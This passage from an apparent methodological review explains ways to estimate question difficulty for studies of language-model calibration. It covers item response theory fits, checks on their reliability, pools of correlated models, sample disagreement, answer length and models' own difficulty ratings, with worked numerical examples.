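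More respondents would fix this, but at 30 minutes per attempt, having 300 people answer each of the 448 questions would take 67,200 hours, and some specialties may not have 300 willing experts. The three professors in the exam study took an average of 2 hours and 15 minutes to rate all 112 questions, or just over a minute each. To support a claim that calibration fails where people can't check the answers, researchers should use solve rates from the people who would do the checking, even if they have to use fewer questions to get thirty or more respondents for each. Ratings make sense for research problems and long professional tasks that only a handful of people could attempt.

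Even then, solve rates for some of the questions are worth collecting to check how well the ratings predict them. Sixty questions are enough to identify useless ratings but too few to measure precisely how well good ratings predict solve rates. If the measured correlation is 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.59. If the true correlation is at the lower end, the results would fail to show nearly all of a real decline in calibration.

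## Estimating difficulty with item response theory

If 60% of one group solve question A and 60% of a much stronger group solve question B, question B is harder. Item response theory (IRT) accounts for such differences in ability by estimating question difficulty and respondent ability together. The respondents can be people or language models.

The simplest version is the one-parameter or *Rasch* model. It gives each respondent an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that

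P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A respondent whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. With an ability of 1, the chance is 73% on a question of difficulty 0 and 27% on a question of difficulty 2. The formula also gives a question's difficulty when the respondent's ability and chance of success are known. A 60% chance means that ability exceeds difficulty by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If everyone in the first group has ability 0 and everyone in the second has ability 2, question A has a difficulty of about −0.4 and question B about 1.6. Someone with ability 1 would have an 80% chance on A and a 36% chance on B.

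The groups must share some respondents or questions, because otherwise an easy question given to a weak group looks the same as a hard question given to a strong one. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that plain averages are misleading when systems attempt different questions, and that IRT recovers the true ranking. Much of the simulated data came from an IRT model, so this shows that IRT works when its assumptions hold, but not that real benchmarks satisfy them.

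### Discrimination, guessing and crossing curves

The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* a to each question, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here are two questions that both have difficulty 0:

| Ability | Discrimination 2 | Discrimination 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% |

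The question with discrimination 2 is harder than the other for weak respondents but easier for strong ones. So if questions differ in discrimination, there may be no single order of difficulty, and sorting by b can put them in the wrong order for the tested model. A better measure in that case is the model's predicted chance of failing each question, given its ability. That ability should be estimated from a separate set of questions.

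The three-parameter model adds a guessing rate c, the chance of success for a respondent with very low ability:

P(right answer) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

On a four-option question with c = 0.25, a = 1 and difficulty 2, a respondent with ability 1 has a 45% chance of answering correctly, compared with 27% when guessing is impossible. Leaving guessing out of the IRT model can produce false findings. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, studied 1,000 open models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On science and math questions, stronger models seemed to lose accuracy more steeply as the questions required deeper reasoning, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the slope. But the correlation was −0.90 for simulated models that could guess and had no such weakness. Weak models already score close to 25%, so their accuracy has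 little room to fall. Once the IRT model included guessing, only a small effect remained.

### From a table of answers to a difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent example of fitting these models to benchmark results. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, they estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks covering math, coding, science, medicine and other subjects.

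The first step is to choose the respondents. If all of them are strong, they will solve every easy question, and the table will not show which easy questions are harder than others. For 21 of the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, drew one model from each, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. These 12 models range from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. The other four benchmarks test agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Small models fail nearly all such tasks, so Sun and colleagues used published results from 15 to 66 proprietary models for these benchmarks.

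The response table has a row for each question and a column for each model, and each cell holds the share of the model's attempts that were correct. Every model made 32 attempts at each question in the smallest math competition sets, four or eight in the other non-agent benchmarks, and one in the agent benchmarks. Repeated attempts give a better estimate of how often one model solves a question, but as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, they do not add independent respondents. If a model lacks the one fact that a question needs, it may fail all 32 times, but those failures still come from only one respondent.

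The researcher then looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most likely. If the abilities are known, the difficulty of a question under the Rasch model is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the observed number. Suppose language models with abilities of −1, 0 and 2 each try a question ten times and produce 15 right answers in total. At a difficulty of b = 0.27, the Rasch model predicts 2.2, 4.3 and 8.5 right answers, which add up to 15. In practice the abilities are also unknown, so software adjusts abilities and difficulties together. Adding the same number to all of them changes none of the predictions, so the researcher has to fix the scale. Sun and colleagues did this with a *prior* (an assumption made before seeing the data) that abilities and difficulties each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

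In the small example, b depends only on the total of 15. It would be the same if the weakest model had supplied most of the right answers. Sun and colleagues prefer IRT to plain failure rates because difficulty should depend on the ability of the models that fail a question, but the Rasch model doesn't use this information when every model tries every question equally often. It then puts the questions in the same order as their solve rates and changes only the distances between them, although the guessing term for multiple-choice questions makes this approximate. A researcher who has a complete table and only wants to sort questions into thirds therefore gains almost nothing from a Rasch fit. The fit is useful when some answers are missing, when new questions must be placed on an existing scale, or when the distances matter.

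The two-parameter model takes account of who solved each question, but it needs many more respondents. On 21 of the 25 benchmarks, a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters favored the Rasch model. On the other four, the two-parameter fit appeared unreliable. Sun and colleagues ran the estimation four times from different starting points. On a set of Chinese college entrance questions, the two-parameter runs did not agree closely enough and produced 983 numerical warnings, while the Rasch runs agreed and produced none. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports a similar failure with 15 models. The estimation did not converge, and difficulties ranged from −31.9 to 25.2 on a scale where most values should lie within a few units of zero. The paper cites a usual minimum of 200 respondents for a stable two-parameter fit. The use of the Rasch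 model in small studies therefore mostly reflects a lack of data, and is not evidence that all questions discriminate equally well or that their curves don't cross.

An IRT fit can also fail to converge when the table of results is large. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, ran a widely used IRT package on the results of 2,211 models, and it failed on the four largest of six benchmarks. They attribute such failures partly to questions that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong. Their own algorithm handled all six benchmarks, so a failed fit may be due to the software.

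### Checking the fit

If one ability score per model and one difficulty score per question are enough to predict performance, stronger models should do better than weaker ones on nearly every question. Sun and colleagues counted how often the reverse happened. The stronger model of a pair did worse in about 5% of comparisons on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and in 26% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Lucky guesses explain some of this difference, since MedQA is multiple choice, but models have probably also learned different medical facts. All the benchmarks passed because the cutoff was 30%, which seems lenient for a study that needs difficulty estimates for individual questions.

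Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* how large such departures can be. They analyzed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two variants of one small model appear similarly able on a task about funny misspellings of names, with scores of 109 and 113 out of 250. But one was about 30 percentage points better on questions where option A was right, and the other was about 35 points better where C was right. Neither the Rasch model nor the two-parameter model can represent this, because both give the more able respondent a better chance on every question. Shuffling the answer options between attempts should remove much of this particular problem.

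IRT also assumes that a respondent's answers to different questions are independent once we know the respondent's ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption can fail even for models that keep no memory between questions. For example, a model that has read about an obscure treaty will probably get two questions about it right. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, where 17 models graded students' answers to science questions. Many of the student answers were to the same question, so the researchers added a term for how well each model did on each question.

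The last check is whether a different set of respondents would produce the same difficulty estimates. Sun and colleagues removed each of their 12 models in turn and refitted using the other 11. The new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones on every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. Sun and colleagues conclude that 12 models are enough.

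This test is much weaker than it looks because the two sets of difficulties share 11 models. Even if the questions did not differ in difficulty and every answer were a coin toss, the solve rates from 12 models and from 11 of those 12 would have a correlation of √(11/12), or about 0.96. If each model adds the same amount of independent noise, the average correlation of 0.97 that Sun and colleagues found for one set of logic puzzles corresponds to a reliability of only about 0.36, and their average of 0.998 for the three AIME competition sets corresponds to about 0.96. These figures are rough because some models add more noise than others, but they suggest that difficulty estimates from 12 models are very reliable on some benchmarks and unreliable on others.

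Splitting the respondents into two halves is a fairer test. When Cong and colleagues did this, the difficulties estimated from each half correlated at about 0.79, while the abilities estimated from two halves of the student answers correlated above 0.99. They also simulated answers from their fitted model and fitted those, which recovered the abilities almost perfectly (0.999 on one of their two data sets) but the difficulties less well (0.90). Each ability is estimated from a large number of graded answers, but each difficulty from only 17 models. Papers that use IRT to rank models can therefore report excellent reliability even though the difficulties, which matter for a calibration study, are much noisier.

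### Twelve models or thousands

Leaderboards that publish results for individual questions offer far larger pools of models. Kordi and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models, depending on the data set, and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They then tested newer models not used in the fit, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest.

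| Study | Models | IRT model | Check on the difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 12 on most benchmarks | Rasch, with guessing for multiple choice | Leave one out: 0.97 or higher on average |
| Cong and colleagues | 17 | Rasch, with a term for shared questions | Separate halves: 0.79 |
| Paquin and Jain | 1,000 | Two-parameter | Separate halves: 0.99 |
| Kordi and colleagues | 4,354 to 5,870 | Rasch | Newer models do worse in harder groups |

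The large pools look far better in this table, but many of their models are closely related. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 leaderboard entries contained 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of model family and size. Most of the rest were further-trained versions of the same base models. A random split puts versions of the same base model in both halves, which accounts for part of the 0.99. Keeping each family together in one half would be a better test.

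Related models repeat one another's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agree more in their errors, so the problem may be worst among the strong models that a study of hard questions relies on most. If the answers of n models have an average correlation of ρ, the pool carries about as much information as

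n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models counted as about 2.2, and no number of similar models would count as more than about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got about two votes from 32 models on similar tasks.

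Those figures are too pessimistic for measuring difficulty. Models' errors are correlated partly because some questions are harder for all of them, which is what a difficulty measure should detect. Only the correlation that remains after accounting for difficulty reduces the pool's effective size. But even a small remaining correlation matters in a large pool. If it is 0.02, 4,000 models are equivalent to 49 independent ones. A pool of about fifty models from different families might therefore be nearly as good as the whole leaderboard.

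The researchers can also run a small pool of current models themselves, under the same conditions as the model they are testing. A leaderboard's conditions are fixed, and its models are often a year or two old.

The respondents should not include the tested model, because its own mistakes would then affect the difficulty estimates. Its answer to a question can change the solve rate by about 8 percentage points in a pool of 12 respondents, and by 0.025 points in a pool of 4,000. Removing the tested model from a large pool may not be enough if two hundred other versions of the same base model remain.

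A method that Takayama and Shimizu propose for small pools has a similar risk. They replace each right or wrong mark with the probability the model gave to the right option, which carries more information. But if the respondents include the tested model or a closely related one, its confidence becomes part of the difficulty measure.

### Questions that everyone or no one solves

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a question gives the most information about respondents whose ability is close to its difficulty. Likewise, respondents who are far too strong or too weak for a question provide little information about how hard it is. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of a difficulty estimate is roughly 1/√(Σ p(1 − p)), where p is each respondent's chance of success. If 12 models answer once each, the standard error is 0.58 when each has a 50% chance of success and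 1.32 when each has a 5% chance.

If nobody solves a question, the data put no upper limit on its difficulty, so the estimate depends largely on the prior. Suppose 12 models of ability 0 each fail a question once. The most probable difficulty is about 1.8 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and about 2.8 if the standard deviation is 2. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) reports that its ordinary IRT estimates were unusable with 50 models, partly because almost every model failed some of the questions.

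*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and in some such cases the test itself was flawed. Researchers studying calibration should put questions that no model solves in a separate group, check their answer keys, and not rely on small differences in their estimated difficulty. Adding stronger models to the pool helps only if the answer keys are correct.

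### Difficulties from models do not carry over to people

Researchers sometimes use language models as stand-ins for students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. The models' answers were too accurate, which makes all the questions look easy, and too uniform, which leaves too little variation to tell the questions apart. Results improved considerably when the prompt described a particular student, for example one who can subtract simple fractions but can't borrow from a whole number. Such a description has to come from someone who knows which skills the test requires.

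Putting people and models in the same response table doesn't solve the problem, because the Rasch model would then treat each question as equally hard for a person and a model of the same overall ability. Long multiplication without a calculator is an exception. When a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability, psychologists call this *differential item functioning*. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests for it with translated questions. It uses the questions whose difficulty ranks vary least across languages to line up the scales, then tests whether each of the other questions has become easier or harder. The same steps would work for people and models, though finding questions that are equally hard for both would take some care. Until someone has done this for a set of questions, difficulty estimated from models' answers is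 evidence only about models.

### How the spread of difficulty changes a calibration figure

After estimating the difficulties, Sun and colleagues measured how evenly each benchmark's questions are spread between its easiest and its hardest. They rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and calculated how far, on average, the questions would have to move to be evenly spaced. This average distance was at least 0.10 in 10 of the 25 benchmarks, including the math set MATH-500, the coding set HumanEval, MedQA and three science subjects from MMLU-Pro.

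An even spread is a convention and not a standard that every benchmark should meet. A perfectly ordinary bell curve that spans six standard deviations would be about 0.12 away from it. The rescaling also depends on the easiest and hardest questions, whose difficulties are the least certain. But the uneven spread has a real effect on calibration results, because the calibration gap for a whole benchmark is an average over its questions. Suppose that a model's gap is −0.02 on easy questions, +0.08 on medium ones and +0.23 on hard ones:

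| Easy / medium / hard questions | Calibration gap for the whole benchmark |
|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | +0.025 |
| One third each | +0.097 |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | +0.175 |

The model behaves identically in all three rows, but a reader who saw only the totals might conclude that it is well calibrated in one subject and badly overconfident in another. Similarly, when a company replaces an old benchmark with a harder one, the reported gap can rise even if the model's behavior hasn't changed. ECE also depends on the mix of difficulties, but less simply, because overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones can cancel within a confidence bin. Researchers should report the gap for each difficulty group. If they need one number, they can weight the groups by a stated mix, such as the mix of questions that users ask.

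Reweighting can't help where a benchmark has no questions. In AIME24, the 30 questions from the 2024 competition, the five widest gaps between question difficulties cover half of the difficulty range. HumanEval has 164 questions, but its five widest gaps still cover 42%. A smooth curve of calibration against difficulty on either set would be largely interpolated. Sun and colleagues filled some of the gaps by having a language model rewrite existing questions to be harder or easier. They ran the original models on each new question, kept the old ability estimates fixed, and solved for the difficulty as in the example with three models above. This puts the new questions on the old scale, but it requires knowing the correct answer to each one.

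### Predicting difficulty from the text

Predicting difficulty from a question's text alone would require neither respondents nor an answer key. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,000 advanced math problems to 35 models and estimated Rasch difficulties from the results. It then trained a small network to predict which of two problems is harder, using numerical summaries of their text. The researchers used this network as a reward for training another model to write harder problems, and most of the models they tested did worse on the rewritten competition problems. This is indirect evidence that the network's predictions track difficulty, but scores can also fall because rewriting makes a problem unclear, and the researchers had to filter out problems that were unsolvable or had wrong answers.

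Predictions are much weaker across a broad test. Paquin and Jain tried to predict the difficulty of MMLU questions from a similar summary of the question and its answer options, and explained only 13% of the variation. The subject of each question alone explained 14%, and the two together explained 16%. Explaining 13% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, so sorting questions by such a prediction would hide most of a real change in the calibration gap, as weak expert ratings do.

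## Using model disagreement, answer length and models' own ratings

When nobody can check the answers, researchers can still measure how much models disagree on a question, how long the question or answer is, and how hard models rate it. These measures also take little extra work, since researchers have often already collected the necessary answers. But each can mislead in ways a larger sample won't fix.

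### Measuring disagreement

To measure disagreement, researchers collect several answers to one question, either by asking different models once each or by sampling one model repeatedly. They then group the answers that mean the same thing. For multiple choice, they only need to count how many answers chose each letter. For free text, a second model can check whether two answers imply each other, and those that do are grouped together.

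The simplest score is the share of answers in the largest group, which Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, uses for a panel of four models from different developers. Another is *entropy*, which takes account of every group. If p_k is the share of answers in group k,

H = −Σ p_k × log₂ p_k

Suppose eight answers to one question split 5–2–1 and eight answers to another split 5–1–1–1. The largest group has 62.5% of the answers in both cases, but the entropy is 1.30 bits for the first question and 1.55 for the second. Entropy is 0 when all eight answers agree and 3 bits when all eight differ.

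Both scores rely on right answers matching each other and wrong ones differing, which is often the case. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) had 34 models answer 169 radiology questions. When the majority answer was right, a median of 88% of the models had chosen it, compared with 56% when it was wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a quick check by a second model, which reads the first model's answer without writing its own, predicts errors better than the first model's own uncertainty does. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two works even better, but takes ten to a hundred times as much compute.

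### When disagreement is confidence under another name

Many calibration studies compute confidence from repeated samples. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, the model's confidence in it is 0.7. A study that also measures difficulty by the disagreement among those samples has defined difficulty as one minus confidence. It might get results like these invented ones:

| Samples that agree | Label | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
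|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Easy | 1.00 | 0.88 | +0.12 |
| 7 of 10 | Medium | 0.70 | 0.68 | +0.02 |
| 4 of 10 | Hard | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.08 |

The model's apparent shift from overconfidence to underconfidence as questions get harder is just the pattern in a reliability diagram (a plot of accuracy against confidence), with confidence relabeled as difficulty. Drawing ten new samples to measure difficulty hardly helps, because both sets of samples estimate the same underlying share of matching answers. The problem is milder when the model states its confidence in words, but it probably remains if the model tends to state less confidence on questions where its answers vary.

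The solution is to define difficulty without using the model's confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested several confidence measures, including one based on three samples, but grouped their questions by education level. With the sampling method, GPT-4o's ECE in chemistry was 0.22 on high school questions, 0.35 on college questions and 0.57 on expert questions. Sorting by confidence could not have caused this rise, because the samples were not used to form the groups.

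### Errors that one model repeats

A model that makes the same mistake every time shows no disagreement. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers to each medical question from a system built on a small open model. On MedQA, all eight agreed in the first round on 59% of the questions, and 100 of these 746 unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Sorting by disagreement would put all these questions in the easiest group. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports the same problem in twelve models, each of which gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12% to 27% of 1,700 questions.

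More samples from the same model don't help much. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer, ten times per item. On the main set of items, the ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. By the formula for correlated respondents in the previous section, even unlimited samples from one of these models would be equivalent to no more than two independent judgments.

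An experiment on economics problems shows that a question can become harder with little change in how much a model's repeated answers disagree. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models sixty graduate-level problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage, and ran every version five times. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points but, on average, barely changed how consistently the models repeated their answers. Models with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent because they repeated the same wrong answer. Akimitsu used the setting that minimizes randomness, which makes this a hard test for a disagreement measure, but many benchmark runs use that setting too.

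Even when one model's answers vary, the cause may be specific to that model. Cui notes that a single model's errors reflect both the question's difficulty and the model's own weaknesses. This is the main reason to compare several models.

### Errors that models share

Suppose a panel of models answers 200 questions, agreeing unanimously on 100 and splitting on the rest. Ten of the unanimous answers are wrong. The tested model gives the same answers as the panel on the unanimous questions, with 95% confidence. On the split questions it averages 75% confidence and gets 60% right. Now suppose that human solve rates would class 20 of the unanimous questions as hard, including the ten that the models got wrong. The two ways of sorting give different results:

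| Sorted by | Group | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model agreement | Easy | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| Model agreement | Hard | 100 | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Human solve rate | Easy | 80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| Human solve rate | Hard | 120 | 0.78 | 0.58 | +0.20 |

The gap rises by 0.10 from easy to hard in one sort and by 0.25 in the other. The model was 95% confident in the ten shared errors, which are its most overconfident answers in the set. Sorting by agreement puts them among the easy questions, and nobody would notice this without an answer key.

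Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistake:

| Study | Questions | Same wrong answer when models err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | Academic, four options, 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | Academic, mostly ten options, 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* | Questions about images, 3 models | 64–74% | 26–27% |
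| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Law, 15 models | 87% | Not given |

The studies compute chance differently, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one of the 15 models. The majority answer was correct on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. So on many questions, most of the models agreed on a wrong answer while a minority had the right one.

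Unanimous errors are also common enough to matter. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option on 134 of 1,500 questions, and that option didn't match the answer key. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys, in which case classifying them as easy based on model agreement was correct, but only a person checking the questions can determine which ones.

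How often a whole panel falls for the same wrong answer depends on how often all its members are wrong and on how strongly one wrong answer attracts them. Liu writes this as

P(all M models give one wrong answer) = s^M × P(all M are wrong)

where s is the chance that a model that errs picks the most attractive wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on 20% of questions and s is 0.6, they will agree on a wrong answer on 0.6⁴ × 0.20, or about 2.6% of questions. The formula suggests that shared errors soon disappear as the panel grows, but it uses one value of s for every question. On a truly misleading question s may be close to 1, and adding models will then make little difference.

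Liu's own panel was unanimously wrong on none of 60 AIME problems, 3.0% of GPQA Diamond and 14.3% of a sample of MMLU-Pro. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so there are many possible wrong answers. Liu attributes the high MMLU-Pro figure to its ten-option format, which forces models to give the same wrong answers. But GPQA has only four options, so the format can't explain why its figure is lower. The panel's majority answer was right on 37% of GPQA and 46% of MMLU-Pro, which are low scores for recent models, so a more accurate panel might be unanimously wrong less often.

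A more varied panel can avoid some shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and computed the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They compared this with the share expected if the two erred independently:

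expected = h × pᵢpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)

excess = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two error rates, and h is the chance that two wrong answers from the other models match. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.3 and h = 0.5, the expected share is 0.10. If the observed share is 0.25, the excess is 0.16. The average excess was 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most similar and 0.09 for the least similar. The measure of similarity was how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's.

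A panel of dissimilar models should therefore have about half the excess. But the correction through h also removes the effect of plausible wrong options, which most models tend to choose however much they differ. These options make a hard question look easy, just as similarity between the models does.

Researchers can look for shared errors without an answer key by challenging unanimous answers. Wang and colleagues had their medical system search for evidence against its unanimous answer and then answer again. The system changed 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and 3% to 6% of its right ones. An answer that changes is therefore more likely to have been wrong than one that stays the same, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

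### Question length and reference-answer length

Question length is a poor measure of difficulty unless the questions share a template in which every added sentence adds a step. A question can be longer because it requires more work, contains distractions or gives more help. Akimitsu's irrelevant passages added a median of 37 words to problems of about 226 words and made them harder without changing the steps needed to solve them, whereas a hint of the same length would have made them easier.

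The length of a reference answer is a better guide to the number of steps if the answer includes the full working and one person wrote all the solutions in the same style. Akimitsu's worked solutions have a median of 238 words, and the longest has 955. If the reference is only a final answer, its length mostly reflects the format, since even an obscure name is shorter than an explanation. This measure also can't be used for unsolved problems, because they have no reference answer.

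### Length of the model's reasoning

Researchers can count the words or tokens a model writes before it answers a question, whether or not the question has been solved. The count measures difficulty only if models write more before answering harder questions.

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, studied answer length in two small reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH. They sampled ten answers to each question and called a question easy for a model if all ten were right and hard if all ten were wrong. Among the easy questions, the models wrote more on the less easy ones. On MATH, one model used an average of 1,691 tokens on questions that were easy for both models and 2,833 on questions that were easy only for itself.

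Among hard questions, answer length did not consistently increase with difficulty. If it had, each model would have written most on questions that neither ever solved. One model instead averaged 5,846 tokens on the MATH questions that neither solved and 6,646 on those that were hard only for the other model. The other model did write more on the questions that neither solved. In most of the tests, average length was greatest on questions that a model sometimes solved and lower on those it never solved. Sorting by reasoning length would therefore put some of the hardest questions in the middle group, which would obscure part of any decline in calibration.

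Both models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Su and colleagues also stopped every answer at about 8,000 tokens. Since wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, many probably reached the limit, which would have reduced any differences in answer length among the hardest questions.

An answer can also be long because that particular attempt went wrong. When Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each question by length, accuracy was highest among the shorter ones and declined towards the longest. Question difficulty can't explain this, because all ten answers were to the same question. Sorting answers by their own length therefore partly sorts them by whether they were right, which makes the "hard" group look more overconfident than it should. Researchers can avoid this by using the average length of answers from other models, or from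 runs the study doesn't score.

Length can also distort confidence and marking. One common confidence score multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer. If each word has a probability of 0.98, a ten-word answer gets a confidence of 0.82 and a fifty-word answer gets 0.36, even if both are right. Some automatic markers also penalize length, because they score answers by word overlap with the reference. Suppose a correct forty-word answer contains all five words of the reference. The overlap score is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that match (12.5%) and the share of the reference's words that appear (100%), which is only 0.22. A marker with a cutoff of 0.3 would count this answer as wrong.

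Together, these two biases make confidence appear to predict errors better than it does, because long answers get both low confidence and bad marks. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a baseline that uses only answer length. The baseline was competitive with real uncertainty scores when marking relied on word overlap or similar methods, but came last when a language model did the marking.

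The effect of marking errors on measured calibration depends on how researchers measure confidence. If the model states about 90% confidence regardless of answer length, but the marker wrongly fails more long answers, the calibration gap will grow with length even if true accuracy doesn't change. Marking a few dozen each of short and long answers by hand would reveal the marker's bias.

### Difficulty ratings by models

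The most direct way to measure difficulty without an answer key is to ask a model how hard a question is. This assumes that a model can judge difficulty from the text, and most of the evidence suggests that models do this poorly.

Zhang and Martinez asked their seven models to rate each item from 1 to 5. The correlation between a model's ratings and its errors was only 0.18 to 0.31. The models rated almost everything as easy. One put all 250 items at level 1 or 2, and another put 181 of 244 at level 1, so its ratings can't be divided into equal thirds. The models were rating how hard it was to check an answer against a reference, which may be easier to misjudge than how hard it is to solve a problem.

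Akimitsu asked for ratings from 1 to 10 in a separate conversation and told the models not to solve the problem. These ratings used most of the scale, with a mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so compression towards "easy" is not universal. They still had a correlation of only −0.185 with accuracy:

| Model's own rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 67% |
| Second quarter | 68% |
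| Third quarter | 59% |
| Hardest quarter | 38% |

The models' ratings separated the hardest problems from the rest but did not order the easier half by difficulty. A study that relies on such ratings would do better to compare the quarter rated hardest with everything else than to draw a curve across the whole scale. The models also rated the problems with an irrelevant passage slightly easier than the originals, by 0.18 points, although they solved fewer of them. The difference in ratings could be due to chance (p = 0.071), but the ratings showed no sign of rising with the added difficulty.

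Models' ratings are also a poor guide to what people find hard. Brant and colleagues compared ratings by ten models with the official difficulties of their Brazilian exam questions. With each model's best prompt, the rank correlations ranged from only 0.10 to 0.37. Every model also underestimated difficulty by a nearly uniform amount, about 1 point on a ten-point scale for most and about 3 for OpenAI's o3. This second error doesn't matter if researchers only need to sort the questions, because it leaves their order unchanged. Ratings also depended on the prompt's wording. GPT-4o's rating of a typical question varied across eight prompts with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

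As with weak expert ratings, a study that sorted questions by a rating with a correlation of 0.3 would measure only about 30% of a real difference in the calibration gap, so it would need roughly eleven times as many questions to detect that difference.

Researchers should also be careful about asking models to predict their own success. Xu and colleagues showed models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, before collecting any answers. This reduced overconfidence on the hardest questions. In expert chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.16, compared with 0.49 when it was asked for an answer and a confidence together. But GPT-4o's estimates still changed less with difficulty than people's did in an earlier psychology experiment, and the other two models' estimates hardly changed at all. More importantly, a model's estimate of its own success is its confidence, so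 a study that uses it to measure difficulty is again sorting questions by confidence. Difficulty ratings should therefore come from models other than the one tested, and refer to difficulty for a stated group, such as first-year medical students.

Researchers should also ask for the rating separately from the answer. When Zhang and Martinez added the request for a rating to the main prompt, the two smallest models changed more than two of their ten judgments on over 20% of the items.

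Models may contain better information about difficulty than their ratings show. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a simple classifier to read the difficulty of math problems from a model's internal activity. The classifier's signal differed substantially from the model's uncertainty about its next word, so it was not just a measure of confidence. However, training such a classifier requires problems that people have already rated for difficulty and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their strongest models.

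## How far the measures agree

Different measures of difficulty usually agree only weakly when applied to the same questions. Rank correlations between difficulty for people and difficulty for language models mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.55. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, but poor labels or a badly chosen set of questions can produce equally low correlations.

### Difficulty labels and models' results

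Kordi and colleagues made the widest comparison. They compared their Rasch difficulties, based on thousands of models, with labels that other researchers use to stand for difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of the question or correct answer. These are the highest and lowest correlations they report:

| Data set | Label | Rank correlation with difficulty for models |
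|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
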